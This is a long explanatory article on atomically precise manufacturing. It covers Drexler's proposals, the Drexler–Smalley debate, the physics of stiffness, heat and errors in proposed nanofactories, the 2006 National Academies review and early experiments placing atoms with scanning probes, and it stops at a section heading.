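# Nanotechnology and Advanced AI: Molecular Manufacturing, How AI Could Speed It Up, and When It Might Arrive

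## What molecular manufacturing means and where the idea came from

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing (APM), is a proposed technology in which nanoscale machines would build products by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions, so that the atoms of the finished object are where the design requires. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a typical atom is 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across. Nobody has built such a system, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into its risks, found no scientific consensus on whether one could be built.

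Chemists already make molecules with every atom in its place by mixing ingredients under conditions that favor the reaction they want. The molecules in the flask collide at random, and some meet at the right angle and with enough energy to react. In molecular manufacturing, a machine would instead hold one reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on a half-built structure, and bring the two together until a bond forms only there. This is called mechanosynthesis. A large object may contain a million chemically identical sites, and a machine could in principle add a molecule to just one of them, which chemists can't do by mixing.

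### Feynman's talk and Drexler's paper

Most histories of the idea begin with *Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman (1959) gave to the American Physical Society in December 1959. He asked why nobody had yet written an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and then how small a factory could be. He proposed building smaller and smaller machines in stages. An operator would move a set of levers, and motors would copy the movements in mechanical hands a quarter of the normal size. Those hands would make quarter-size tools and then ten more sets of hands, each a quarter of their own size, and so on, until "a billion tiny factories" were drilling and stamping in parallel. Material would be no obstacle, because a billion lathes at 1/4,000 of the usual scale contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Near the end he considered arranging atoms one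 by one, and saw nothing in physics against it as long as the arrangement was chemically stable.

The talk's role in starting the field is doubtful. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008) found three citations of it in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. The scientists who replied to Toumey about the field's key instruments said the talk had not influenced their work. Feynman himself, returning to the subject in 1983, doubted that the shrinking hands were a sensible technique.

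K. Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came across a mention of the talk while gathering references for his own paper, *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981). In it, he took the opposite approach. Living cells are full of molecules that already work as machines, so an engineer could start with those and build upwards.

Most of these molecules are proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds, in an order that a gene specifies. The chain typically folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Some proteins speed up one particular reaction, some serve as struts or cables, and a few turn like motors. Drexler's plan was to design new proteins.

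The obvious objection in 1981 was that chemists could not predict how even a natural protein would fold from its amino acid sequence. Drexler replied that prediction and design are different problems. Scientists have to explain every protein that evolution has produced, including many that are barely stable, because natural selection favors proteins that fold, whether or not people can predict how. Engineers can choose their sequences, and need only some that fold reliably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids allows about 10<sup>1300</sup> sequences. If only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, there would still be 10<sup>600</sup> usable designs. This makes it very plausible that good designs exist, but gives no method for finding one. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler counts forty disappointing years before AI removed the obstacle.

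In Drexler's scheme, designed proteins are only the first step. They assemble into simple machines that hold other molecules in chosen positions while bonds form. Those machines then make parts for a second generation, built not from protein but from compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions, which can work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures where a protein would fail. He argued for this by analogy rather than proof, matching struts, cables, motors and production lines to molecules that do similar jobs in cells. Anyone who denied the conclusion, he wrote, had to hold that people would never design proteins, that proteins cannot make up complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second-generation machines. Protein design has since succeeded. Doubt now centres on the step from protein to harder materials, and the physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy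 that he was sceptical of it.

### Two books and a drifting word

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to the general public. Its central concept was the molecular assembler, which Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe as a device resembling an industrial robot that holds and positions reactive groups of atoms to control when and where each reaction happens. Drexler also wrote about medicine, space and war, and included a chapter on thinking machines, so the link between nanotechnology and AI is about as old as public discussion of assemblers and their dangers.

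In molecular manufacturing as Drexler now describes it, machinery would constrain the motions of reactive molecules so that they bond in the right place. He had earlier written that assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, and readers pictured tiny robots picking up loose atoms like bricks. He has since disowned that picture, telling Open Philanthropy that APM does not include a universal assembler and that "atom by atom" is technically inaccurate. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT dissertation, is the better basis for judging the idea. Its goals are for machinery to position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, for each device to perform more than a million operations a second, and for a system to assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. These figures all come from calculation, not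 from a working device.

The word "nanotechnology" predates Drexler's use of it. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, traces it to a 1974 Japanese conference paper by Norio Taniguchi, who meant precision machining to tolerances finer than a micrometre. *Engines of Creation* popularized the word in Drexler's sense, and researchers in other fields soon applied it to their own work. By 1992, according to Nanotechnology Now, Drexler was using "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish his proposal from their work.

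Government funding then entrenched the broader meaning of nanotechnology. In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme spread over many federal agencies. Lane and Kalil, who had pressed for the initiative inside the White House, report in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005) that Clinton's budget proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in a single year. The official definition, given in the National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers research at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, the use of structures whose small size gives them new properties, and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. It includes much chemistry, electronics and materials science unrelated to molecular factories. The main commercial products McCray cited in 2005 were stain-resistant trousers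 and improved cosmetics. Congress had appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research by 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

Whether this amounted to a hijacking is still disputed. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused the leaders of the new funding coalition of using the appeal of Feynman's vision and then excluding that vision from their definition of the field, partly because they feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their grants. According to an article in The New Atlantis, none of the federal money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed. In *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones calls the hijacking story misleading at almost every point. He argues that Feynman's talk was a loose collection of ideas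 rather than a blueprint, and that the story gives too little credit to Drexler, whose use of biology was his own. Jones also thinks the programme probably funded some work on doing chemistry with a microscope tip, which is close to mechanosynthesis.

The dates support Jones on at least one point. The word's meaning was already changing by 1992, eight years before Clinton's announcement, so the programme cannot have started the change. But Drexler's complaint about neglect still holds, since scattered experiments with microscope tips are far from an effort to build a manufacturing system. Large budgets and a busy industry under the name "nanotechnology" are therefore not evidence of progress towards molecular manufacturing, which is what people have in mind when they connect nanotechnology with advanced AI.

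### Three grades of the technology

Whether APM is possible depends on which version is meant, because the name covers a modest claim and some very strong ones. Ben Snodin, a researcher who has worked on nanotechnology strategy, distinguishes three grades.

Core APM is a system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. "Mechanically" means the machines use short-range forces between molecules to steer each small molecule until it forms a stable bond with the growing product.

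Complex APM adds most of the factory-like features of Drexler's proposal. The parts are very stiff, the system works in a vacuum, and each machine performs many operations per second. Nanoscale machines pass their output to slightly larger ones, which join the pieces and pass them on again, building up to products a metre or more across. Snodin loosens the requirements slightly for this grade, so machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise, and assembly only mostly mechanical.

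Consequential APM is complex APM that is also economical. It can make a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery produces at least a kilogram of product within three days. This is weaker than what Drexler describes, but it would still be extraordinary. If the product is more machinery, a factory could double itself about twice a week, given materials and energy.

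Snodin also uses a broader term, "advanced nanotechnology", for any nanoscale machinery at least as capable at manufacturing as consequential APM, however it works. This would include equally capable systems with softer parts or less mechanical steering.

Core APM is certainly possible, because every living cell contains an example of it. The ribosome is a molecular machine that makes proteins. A strand of RNA, copied from a gene, runs through it and serves as the program. Each group of three letters on the strand specifies one amino acid. A carrier molecule brings in that amino acid, and the ribosome holds it against the end of the growing chain while a bond forms. The strand then moves on by three letters. The ribosome is thus an atomically precise machine that builds atomically precise products from a stored design. Drexler noted that its more than fifty protein molecules can assemble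 themselves in a test tube.

The ribosome does not show that stiff machines could do comparable work in a vacuum, much less that a hierarchy of them could build a computer cheaply. A ribosome is flexible, works in water, and depends on random thermal motion to deliver its parts. It makes one class of product, chains of amino acids, which then fold without its guidance. Whole organisms are somewhat better evidence on speed and cost. Some bacteria double their mass in about ten minutes from cheap ingredients, which shows that nanoscale machinery need not be slow or expensive. But a bacterium as a whole is not atomically precise, and its product is more bacteria.

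Nature has no stiff molecular factories, but that doesn't prove that the stronger grades of APM are impossible. As Drexler argued in 1981, evolution finds only what it can reach in small steps, so it could have missed such machines even if they were possible and useful. If evolution always found the best design, bone would be a better structural material than graphite composite. This argument doesn't show that the machines are possible, so the case for complex and consequential APM still rests on calculation, while the case for core APM rests on an example.

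### The microscope and the two routes

Proteins are one place to start building. The other is the scanning tunnelling microscope, or STM, for which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM's Zurich laboratory shared the Nobel Prize in 1986. An STM holds a metal needle, ideally ending in a single atom, within about a nanometre of a surface that conducts electricity. With a small voltage between them, a few electrons cross the gap through a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current changes roughly tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre. As the needle sweeps over the surface, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and the record of those movements is a relief map fine enough to show single atoms.

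The same needle can also push and pull atoms. If it comes close enough to an atom lying loosely on the surface, the attraction between them lets the operator drag the atom to a new place. In a 1990 paper, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM described using this method to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel crystal. They had cooled the crystal almost to absolute zero, according to McCray, and at room temperature the atoms would not have stayed in place.

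The scanning-probe route to APM, which some sources call the "hard path", starts by using these microscopes to place atoms and molecules on hard surfaces, and aims to work up from there to useful structures. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was the only expert Open Philanthropy interviewed who leaned towards it.

The biomolecular route, or "soft path", starts with machines made of designed protein, DNA or similar molecules that fold and assemble themselves in solution. These machines are then used to build harder and more capable ones, in successive steps. Drexler has favoured this route since 1981. Jones also thinks it is more likely than the other route to yield progress, though he has doubts about where it ends.

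Advanced AI is connected to molecular manufacturing in four ways. It can design protein sequences and eventually machine parts, and Drexler expects this design work to determine how fast the field advances. It can also run the microscopes that place atoms, a slow job that has depended on skilled people. In turn, molecular manufacturing could supply cheaper and far more powerful computers, which could make AI more capable. Finally, both technologies could drive economic growth by taking human labour out of production, with AI doing the thinking and molecular factories building goods and more factories.

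## How a molecular factory would work, and the objections to it

Most of the calculations behind the stronger grades of APM are in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. The book starts with the physics of how much small parts shake, how they lose energy, what damages them, and how reactions proceed when a machine forces them. It then designs bearings, gears, motors and pumps, and finally combines them into an example factory. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory would have a mass of about one kilogram and would take about an hour to turn a solution of small organic molecules into a solid object of about the same mass, some 20 centimetres across.

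The example is an exercise in what Drexler calls exploratory engineering, not a blueprint. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) describes the method. The designer picks parts simple enough to model with established physics, leaves wide safety margins, and calculates a lower limit on what a system of such parts could do. Nobody needs to be able to make the parts today, because earlier, cruder generations of molecular machinery are supposed to make them.

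Critics can therefore look for a mistake in the physics, or for something the book glosses over that will not work. Jones mostly does the second. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, from Soft Machines, he writes that the book contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it and that its proposals do not obviously break physical laws, but that many vital components are still "black boxes".

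### Cleaning and sorting the feedstock

The feedstock arrives as a liquid full of small molecules. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler says these molecules would contain common elements such as hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon. The liquid also contains impurities, and a factory that builds with one molecule at a time has to keep nearly all of them out.

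*Nanosystems* does this with wheels set in the factory wall. Each wheel has pockets around its rim that fit one kind of molecule, much as an enzyme fits the molecule it works on. A molecule settles into a pocket on the liquid side, the wheel carries it through the wall, and a small rod pushes it out. Wrong molecules sometimes get in, so the design puts several wheels in series. If each wheel let through one impurity in a thousand, five in a row would let through one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The molecules end up on a conveyor in single file, all facing the same way.

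Beyond the wheels, the factory works in a vacuum, because its reactive molecules would otherwise combine with oxygen or water before they reached the workpiece. Even at a billionth of atmospheric pressure, gas molecules strike each atom of a surface about once a second. Physicists who use STMs pump their chambers down to pressures thousands of times lower, and still find stray atoms on their samples after some hours.

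The small size of a factory's chambers would help keep them empty. At a billionth of atmospheric pressure, a chamber one micrometre across contains a gas molecule only about 2 percent of the time. Keeping it that empty would be harder while feedstock comes in, products go out and seals slide, and a single oxygen molecule could spoil a tool or a part. Nothing in physics forbids a good enough seal, but nobody has built a chamber of this kind to find out how often it would leak.

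### Forming a bond

In Drexler's design, reactive atoms stay bonded to a larger molecule that serves as a handle, and leave it only as they bond to the workpiece. Drexler has disowned the popular picture of machines placing loose atoms one by one, which could not work for most atoms. A bare carbon atom, for example, can form four bonds and would stick to almost anything it touched, including the tool holding it.

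*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes an illustration from Drexler of how a tool could add one carbon atom to a workpiece. The atom is attached to the tip of the tool by a double bond and has two electrons free for further bonding. The machine pushes it into a strained double bond between two carbon atoms on the workpiece, where it bonds without having to cross an energy barrier. The atom is now bonded to both the workpiece and the tool. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees breaks the weaker of the two parts of the double bond between the tool and the atom. Pulling the tool away then breaks the other part, leaving the atom on the workpiece.

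Most of this work in the example factory happens in mills, where belts running over rollers bring tools and workpieces together. Each station in a mill repeats the same reaction. Jointed arms, which a computer can direct to any spot, handle larger pieces and make unusual parts that don't justify a dedicated mill.

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought such chemistry was impossible. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. His "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around the reaction site, and the many fingers needed to do this wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms themselves. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

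Drexler answered in an open letter, which Baum published in 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither have nor need such fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Smalley replied that a reactive molecule contains several atoms, so it would need even more fingers than a single atom.

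Drexler has the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Smalley was right that it is physically impossible for a machine to put any chosen atom in any chosen place, but *Nanosystems* doesn't describe such a machine. Ribosomes also show that a machine can hold reactive molecules in place and form the right bond without gripping every atom.

Smalley then changed his argument. He agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work in water and so could never make anything that water destroys, or a crystal of silicon, steel, copper or titanium. Drexler answered that his factory contains no enzymes. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site can take the place of a solvent or catalyst. The machinery can hold two molecules in the best alignment while they collide more than a trillion times a second, and it can keep apart molecules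 that would react in unwanted ways. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by ordinary reactions in solution or from hot gases.

The water objection therefore applies to a factory built from enzymes, including the early machines of the biomolecular route, but not to the dry factory that is supposed to follow them. Smalley also overstated the objection. The 2006 National Academies review cites the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis, which works in a strong electric field and not in a watery environment.

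Smalley's argument in his last letter is harder to dismiss. For two molecules to react in the desired way, all their atoms have to move together along a particular path. A robot arm controls only a few directions of movement, so pushing molecules together will usually cause some other reaction, he wrote. Drexler had said that an engineer who gets the wrong product can change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work make up more than "a very, very short list".

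A short list of reactions might be enough, because a factory can use the same few in many places. But each reaction has to work almost every time, and together they have to be able to build the machinery that performs them. Neither man had experiments to show whether such a set exists, and the letters ended without agreement. The question is still open. General physical principles do not settle it either way, and chemists will have to answer it one reaction at a time.

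Moriarty, whose research involves moving atoms with STMs, raised a more specific version of this worry in the comments under Jones's post on Soft Machines. Atoms at the surface of a crystal lack some of their usual neighbours, so they often shift out of their regular positions and bond to each other. Surface scientists call this reconstruction. A gear a few nanometres wide is nearly all surface, so a part that looks stable in a drawing might settle into another shape, and a half-built one might rearrange itself before the next molecule arrived.

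Capping the surface with hydrogen prevents this in diamond. Moriarty called diamond a very good choice because few other materials offer such an orderly surface. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the policy side of molecular manufacturing, had argued that the technology does not depend on any one material and that the chemistry hardly matters for many applications. Moriarty disagreed because he expected similar surface problems in every proposed system. He also noted that, some fifteen years after the IBM logo, nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step of the kind described in *Nanosystems*.

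Moriarty's point is sound, but an unstable surface rules out only a particular material or part, and a designer can try another. Designers still can't treat the chemistry as a detail to fill in later, because if no material allows a complete set of reliable steps, good engineering at larger scales can't make up for that.

### Thermal jitter

At room temperature everything vibrates, and a tool tip that moves too far sideways may bond to the wrong atom. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are only 0.154 nanometres apart. *Nanosystems* devotes a chapter to this problem before it discusses any chemistry.

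The calculation treats the tip as a weight on a spring. The stiffness of the spring, written k<sub>s</sub>, is the force needed to push the tip a given distance. At 10 newtons per metre, for example, pushing it 0.1 nanometres aside takes a billionth of a newton. Pushing the tip a distance x stores an energy of k<sub>s</sub>x²/2. At a temperature T, the likelihood of finding anything in a state of energy E falls off as exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Putting the spring's energy in place of E gives a bell curve of positions, centred on the target, with a standard deviation of

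σ = √(kT/k<sub>s</sub>)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre then gives a σ of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms.

The typical jitter is therefore small enough, but a factory that performs a million operations a second also has to worry about rare, large excursions. The likelihood of finding the tip at a distance d from its target, compared with finding it exactly on target, is

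exp(−k<sub>s</sub>d²/2kT)

For a displacement of 0.1 nanometres at 300 kelvin, the two formulas give:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | σ (nanometres) | Relative likelihood of a 0.1 nm displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | about 6 in a million |
| 20 | 0.014 | about 3 in 100 billion |
| 30 | 0.012 | about 2 in 10<sup>16</sup> |

Doubling the stiffness squares the ratio, so a moderate gain in stiffness makes large displacements much rarer. A displaced tip causes an error only if it reacts in the wrong place, so these ratios are not error rates. But they show why Drexler and Pamlin can expect stiff machinery to make fewer than one assembly error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

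Getting that stiffness is a matter of design. A block of hard material ten nanometres across has a stiffness of around 1,000 newtons per metre, according to Drexler and Pamlin, which cuts σ to 0.002 nanometres. But the tool, arm, joints, frame and clamp form a chain between the tip and the workpiece. These parts act as springs in series, whose stiffnesses combine as 1/k<sub>total</sub> = 1/k<sub>1</sub> + 1/k<sub>2</sub> + …, so the chain is always softer than its softest part. For this reason, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* treats the stiffness of the entire chain as a design constraint, and the arms in Drexler's factory are short and thick.

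Jones accepts the formula. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, however, he writes that keeping the jitter below the width of an atom is clearly necessary for such machines to work, but not obviously sufficient. A machine's many parts all shake at once, and so does its mounting. He asks for simulations of fairly complex machines at realistic temperatures, with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake.

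Some versions of the Brownian motion objection do fail. Brownian motion is the random movement of small objects as surrounding molecules hit them. A passage from Drexler in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains why a machine shakes no more in a gas than in a vacuum. A gas molecule at the machine's temperature is as likely to take energy away as to deliver it, so the average size of the vibrations stays the same, and the formula for σ already covers them. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), a summary of an article by Jones, also lists low Reynolds numbers among the obstacles, meaning that a liquid acts as if it were extremely thick when very small things move through it. That matters for a device swimming in blood, but not for a conveyor in a vacuum.

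Jones thinks thermal noise will cause the most trouble for machines meant to work in ordinary conditions, and less for those kept very cold in an excellent vacuum. In the formulas, jitter depends only on the ratio of stiffness to temperature, so cooling a machine to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen reduces its jitter as much as making it four times stiffer would. Cooling would also make a factory more expensive to run.

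### Soft machinery

Jones's doubts stem from a different idea of good nanoscale engineering. Cells use thermal motion to deliver molecules, fold proteins and drive some of their motors, rather than resisting it by being stiff. In one kind of molecular motor, random motion carries a part back and forth, and the motor uses chemical energy to block the part's return, so that it moves only forwards. American Scientist's review of Jones's book *Soft Machines* quotes him as writing that nanotechnology "will just have to learn to live with" Brownian motion. He proposes either building with biological parts or applying biology's methods to synthetic materials.

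Supporters of the stiff design reply that the same components appear in biology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists natural motors, bearings, struts and ratchets that engineers would easily recognise. A letter in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replying to a 2008 article by Jones, adds that motors of diamond-like material do not need thermal noise to run, and that sealed housings would protect their gears from stray biological particles. It calls the difficulties Jones raised "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers".

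Jones does not claim to have proved the stiff design impossible, and these answers show that he hasn't. But they leave open whether it would work, because the natural bearings and motors are flexible and operate in water. Jones prefers soft machines, which is an objection to one design. If he is right, molecular manufacturing would look more like biology and make different products.

The choice also affects how developers could reach a stiff factory. A solvent carries molecules about and turns them until they face the right way, but in a dry factory, machinery has to do both. In the Open Philanthropy interview, Drexler expects developers to keep using solvents for as long as possible. At an intermediate stage, machines would control a molecule's position while thermal motion still turned it to fit. He has not written much about this transition, according to the notes, and it is the one that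 Jones doubts.

### Speed, friction and heat

Small machines can work quickly because their parts travel shorter distances. At the same speed, a part half as long takes half the time to move its own length, so operating frequency rises as 1/length. Drexler and Pamlin use a speed of 0.1 metres per second, which is slow for a factory robot. At that speed, a device ten nanometres across can make about ten million movements a second.

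Output per kilogram of machinery rises in the same way. A machine half as long handles pieces with an eighth of the mass, but it works twice as fast. Eight such machines weigh the same as the original, and together they process twice as much material in the same time. By this rule, machinery a millionth of the usual length could process a million times as much per kilogram.

In an example Drexler gave Open Philanthropy, parts one nanometre apart travel past a device at 10 centimetres a second, so the device could perform 100 million reactions a second. He divided this by 100 to allow for everything else in the factory, which leaves a million. At that rate, he estimated, a metre-sized factory with enough energy and cooling could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports a longer time, an hour, for the example in *Nanosystems*.

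The energy needed depends on how well the machinery recovers what its reactions release. Drexler suggested that a factory might need five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum, and compared this with the energy needed to extract metals from ore. A pessimistic estimate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, for a separate design, assumes that the machine wastes the full energy of every bond it makes, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules for each carbon atom. For a kilogram of diamond this comes to about 56 million joules, or 15 kilowatt-hours, close to the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium.

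Some of the energy could come from the feedstock. As *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains, building diamond-like parts from hydrogen-rich molecules and oxygen releases energy, much as burning the molecules would. Energy is therefore unlikely to make the products expensive.

Heat is a bigger concern because the factory is so compact. At the pessimistic figure, a one-kilogram machine that made a kilogram of diamond in an hour would give off about 15 kilowatts, more than several electric ovens. *Nanosystems* proposes to carry heat away with coolant in branching channels, like blood vessels. Its list of expected capabilities, which Open Philanthropy reproduces, includes keeping a system at room temperature while it gives off 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre, and using chemical reactions to drive machinery at more than a billion watts per cubic metre. If the cooling works anywhere near as well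 as calculated, heat might slow the factory down but would not stop it.

The 15-kilowatt figure leaves out friction, the subject of another of Jones's Soft Machines challenges. As a machine shrinks, its surface area falls more slowly than its volume, so the forces between surfaces matter more. Engineers already face this problem in microelectromechanical systems, the tiny mechanical devices on silicon chips. As these devices get smaller, many fail because their parts rub or stick together permanently. Jones calls it "an article of faith" among supporters of molecular manufacturing that their machines will escape these problems.

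Some physics supports that faith. When two hard, regular surfaces have different atomic spacings, their bumps do not line up, and the forces that would resist sliding nearly cancel out. Physicists call this superlubricity and have measured it between flakes of graphite. Drexler and Pamlin count on it for surfaces with low friction and no wear, and they would use the attraction between surfaces as a fastener. But a bearing with a flaw or a stray molecule caught inside might behave quite differently from a clean flake. Whether friction would stop a molecular factory from working depends on the design and on how clean the factory stays.

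### Joining small parts into large ones

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms. A single device that placed a million of them per second would need about 1.6 billion years to make one gram. A useful factory would therefore need a huge number of devices working at once, and some way to combine what they make.

Drexler's solution is convergent assembly, in which ever larger machines join the pieces in stages. If each stage joins a thousand pieces into a cube, ten along each side, it multiplies the length by ten, and ten stages are enough to get from a single molecule to a car. The example factory in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also has ten stages. Its mills make blocks up to about one micrometre across, and progressively larger arms then join these into bigger pieces. Larger arms work more slowly.

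The million-fold gain in output per kilogram therefore applies to the smallest machines, not to the whole factory. The final stage assembles large pieces at ordinary speeds, which limits how fast the factory can turn out products. Drexler and Pamlin say that a complete system, from raw materials to products, would produce about as much for its mass as final assembly does in a conventional factory. The advantage is that one small machine would also do the work of the mines, refineries, chip plants and parts suppliers.

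Errors are a greater difficulty. A cube of diamond one micrometre wide contains about 180 billion atoms. Ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand steps, and at that rate every cube would have millions of faults. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's 1991 estimate that assembler arms could keep errors to one in a trillion. If the factory adds one atom at each step, about one cube in six would still have a fault. At the later estimate of one error in 10<sup>15</sup>, about one cube in several thousand would.

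Even so, no large product would be perfect. A kilogram of diamond assembled with one error in 10<sup>15</sup> would have some 50 billion atoms out of place. Drexler's 1991 remark that large products might have "just a few atoms out of place" was too optimistic by his own figures. But such a product would still be far purer than anything industry makes, and the factory could test its blocks and throw away the bad ones. The National Academies list this kind of sorting as one way practical manufacturing systems keep errors from building up. Parts that drift together in a liquid are not tested this way, so the share of good products drops towards zero as the products get more complex.

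The machinery would also break down over time, because heat, ultraviolet light and natural radiation break the bonds between atoms, and one broken bond could jam a mechanism. It would not wear down gradually as a car engine does, since a bond either holds or breaks. STM tips also change when they touch a surface or pick up a stray atom. *Nanosystems* estimates how long components would last and adds spares. Each spare adds mass and complexity, so damage and errors cast more doubt on whether a factory would be affordable and reliable than on whether one could be built.

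*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) argues that present-day engineering should be able to design such a factory, except for the mechanically guided chemistry that makes its parts. This is a large exception, because every stage depends on that chemistry. But the paper suggests that convergent assembly is one of the less doubtful parts of the proposal.

Even a factory that worked might not be worth the effort. Jones argues in Soft Machines that the most important uses of nanotechnology may be in computing, energy and medicine, where the strength of diamond matters less. Softer or more conventional approaches might reach those markets much sooner. This economic judgement would change if the technology became much cheaper to develop.

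### The 2006 review

*A Matter of Size*, a National Academies report, is the most official attempt to judge these questions. Congress had asked only whether self-assembling molecules could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The report found that they could, for products of moderate complexity. It also went beyond this request to consider systems that would build complex products with molecular precision, including Drexler's.

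The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments rest on established science. People can calculate which reactions a proposed machine might perform, how often it would make mistakes, how fast it would run and how much energy it would waste. They can also model whether a finished structure would be stable. Open Philanthropy notes that the review identified no specific technical flaw in these calculations.

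The committee did not trust them as forecasts, however. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which line of research would lead to such systems, what range of reactions, error rate, speed or efficiency they would eventually attain, or how perfect or complex their products could be. Many of the key ideas had never been tried in a laboratory. Researchers could know that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it, and the tools to build it did not exist.

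These two findings are consistent, because a calculation can show how a machine would behave if it were built exactly as drawn without showing whether anyone can build it that way. The committee compared Drexler's work to a 1903 paper on rocket travel by the Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, written long before rockets reached space, and to studies of "space elevators", which would hang from cables of carbon nanotubes and which nobody has built.

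The committee was probably too strict about energy efficiency. It wrote that machines for making large objects would need near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency as well as high speed and very few errors. But a machine that wasted the energy of every bond would use only about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of diamond, which is low enough for many products. The requirement for very few errors is harder to avoid.

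The committee wanted experimental researchers to identify basic steps that the long-term goal depends on, and directions that biochemists were not already pursuing. It also asked for "proof-of-principle" studies of key components that would be useful in their own right. It said funding should go to investigators who could produce demonstrations and connect them to the theoretical models, but it did not name a particular reaction or device to try first.

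Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that the few relevant pages of the Society's report drew on very few sources, including the letters between Drexler and Smalley, and seemed to address the older idea of tiny mobile assemblers. The report therefore has little bearing on the factory in *Nanosystems*.

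Supporters of the diamond-based design have since compiled their own list of unsolved problems. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working on that design, says the list includes Moriarty's and Jones's criticisms and calls it "almost certainly incomplete". In a later interview, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *what kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones said that design software from the company Nanorex had helped make some progress on three of his six challenges, including thermal noise and friction, but that progress seemed to have stopped around 2008.

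## Experiments that build structures by placing atoms

Arranging the 35 xenon atoms of the IBM logo in 1989 took "many hours, if not days", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*. The logo showed that people could place atoms where they wanted, but xenon hardly reacts with anything, so none of the atoms formed a chemical bond. A molecular factory would also have to make and break strong bonds at chosen places, which took researchers much longer to achieve.

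### From loose atoms to bonded ones

Much of the early progress came on silicon. Covering a clean silicon crystal with hydrogen makes its surface unreactive. In the 1990s, researchers learned to remove single hydrogen atoms with a pulse of current from an STM tip. *Atomic-scale manipulation and in situ characterization with scanning tunneling microscopy* (2019) reviews this technique. Each missing hydrogen leaves a silicon atom with an unused bond, called a dangling bond, and a suitable gas will react only at those spots. Laboratories have used this method to make transistors that work with a single phosphorus atom. But gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and researchers have placed only a few elements with atomic precision, including phosphorus and arsenic.

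Other groups moved atoms vertically between the tip and the surface. In 1998 Dujardin and colleagues did this by touching a germanium surface with an STM tip. In 2003 Oyabu and colleagues did it with an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on its tip and so doesn't need a current. Sugimoto and colleagues drew patterns in 2008 by swapping atoms between tip and surface. In 2017 Huff and colleagues pressed single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon, which gave them a way to erase mistakes.

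The tip limits all these experiments. Researchers often prepare a metal tip by poking it into the surface. This leaves an unknown arrangement of atoms at the end, which can change during an experiment, making the tip too unpredictable for manufacturing. Picking up a known molecule on the tip helps with imaging, but it had not made bond-forming reactions repeatable without a voltage.

### Swapping the tip and the surface

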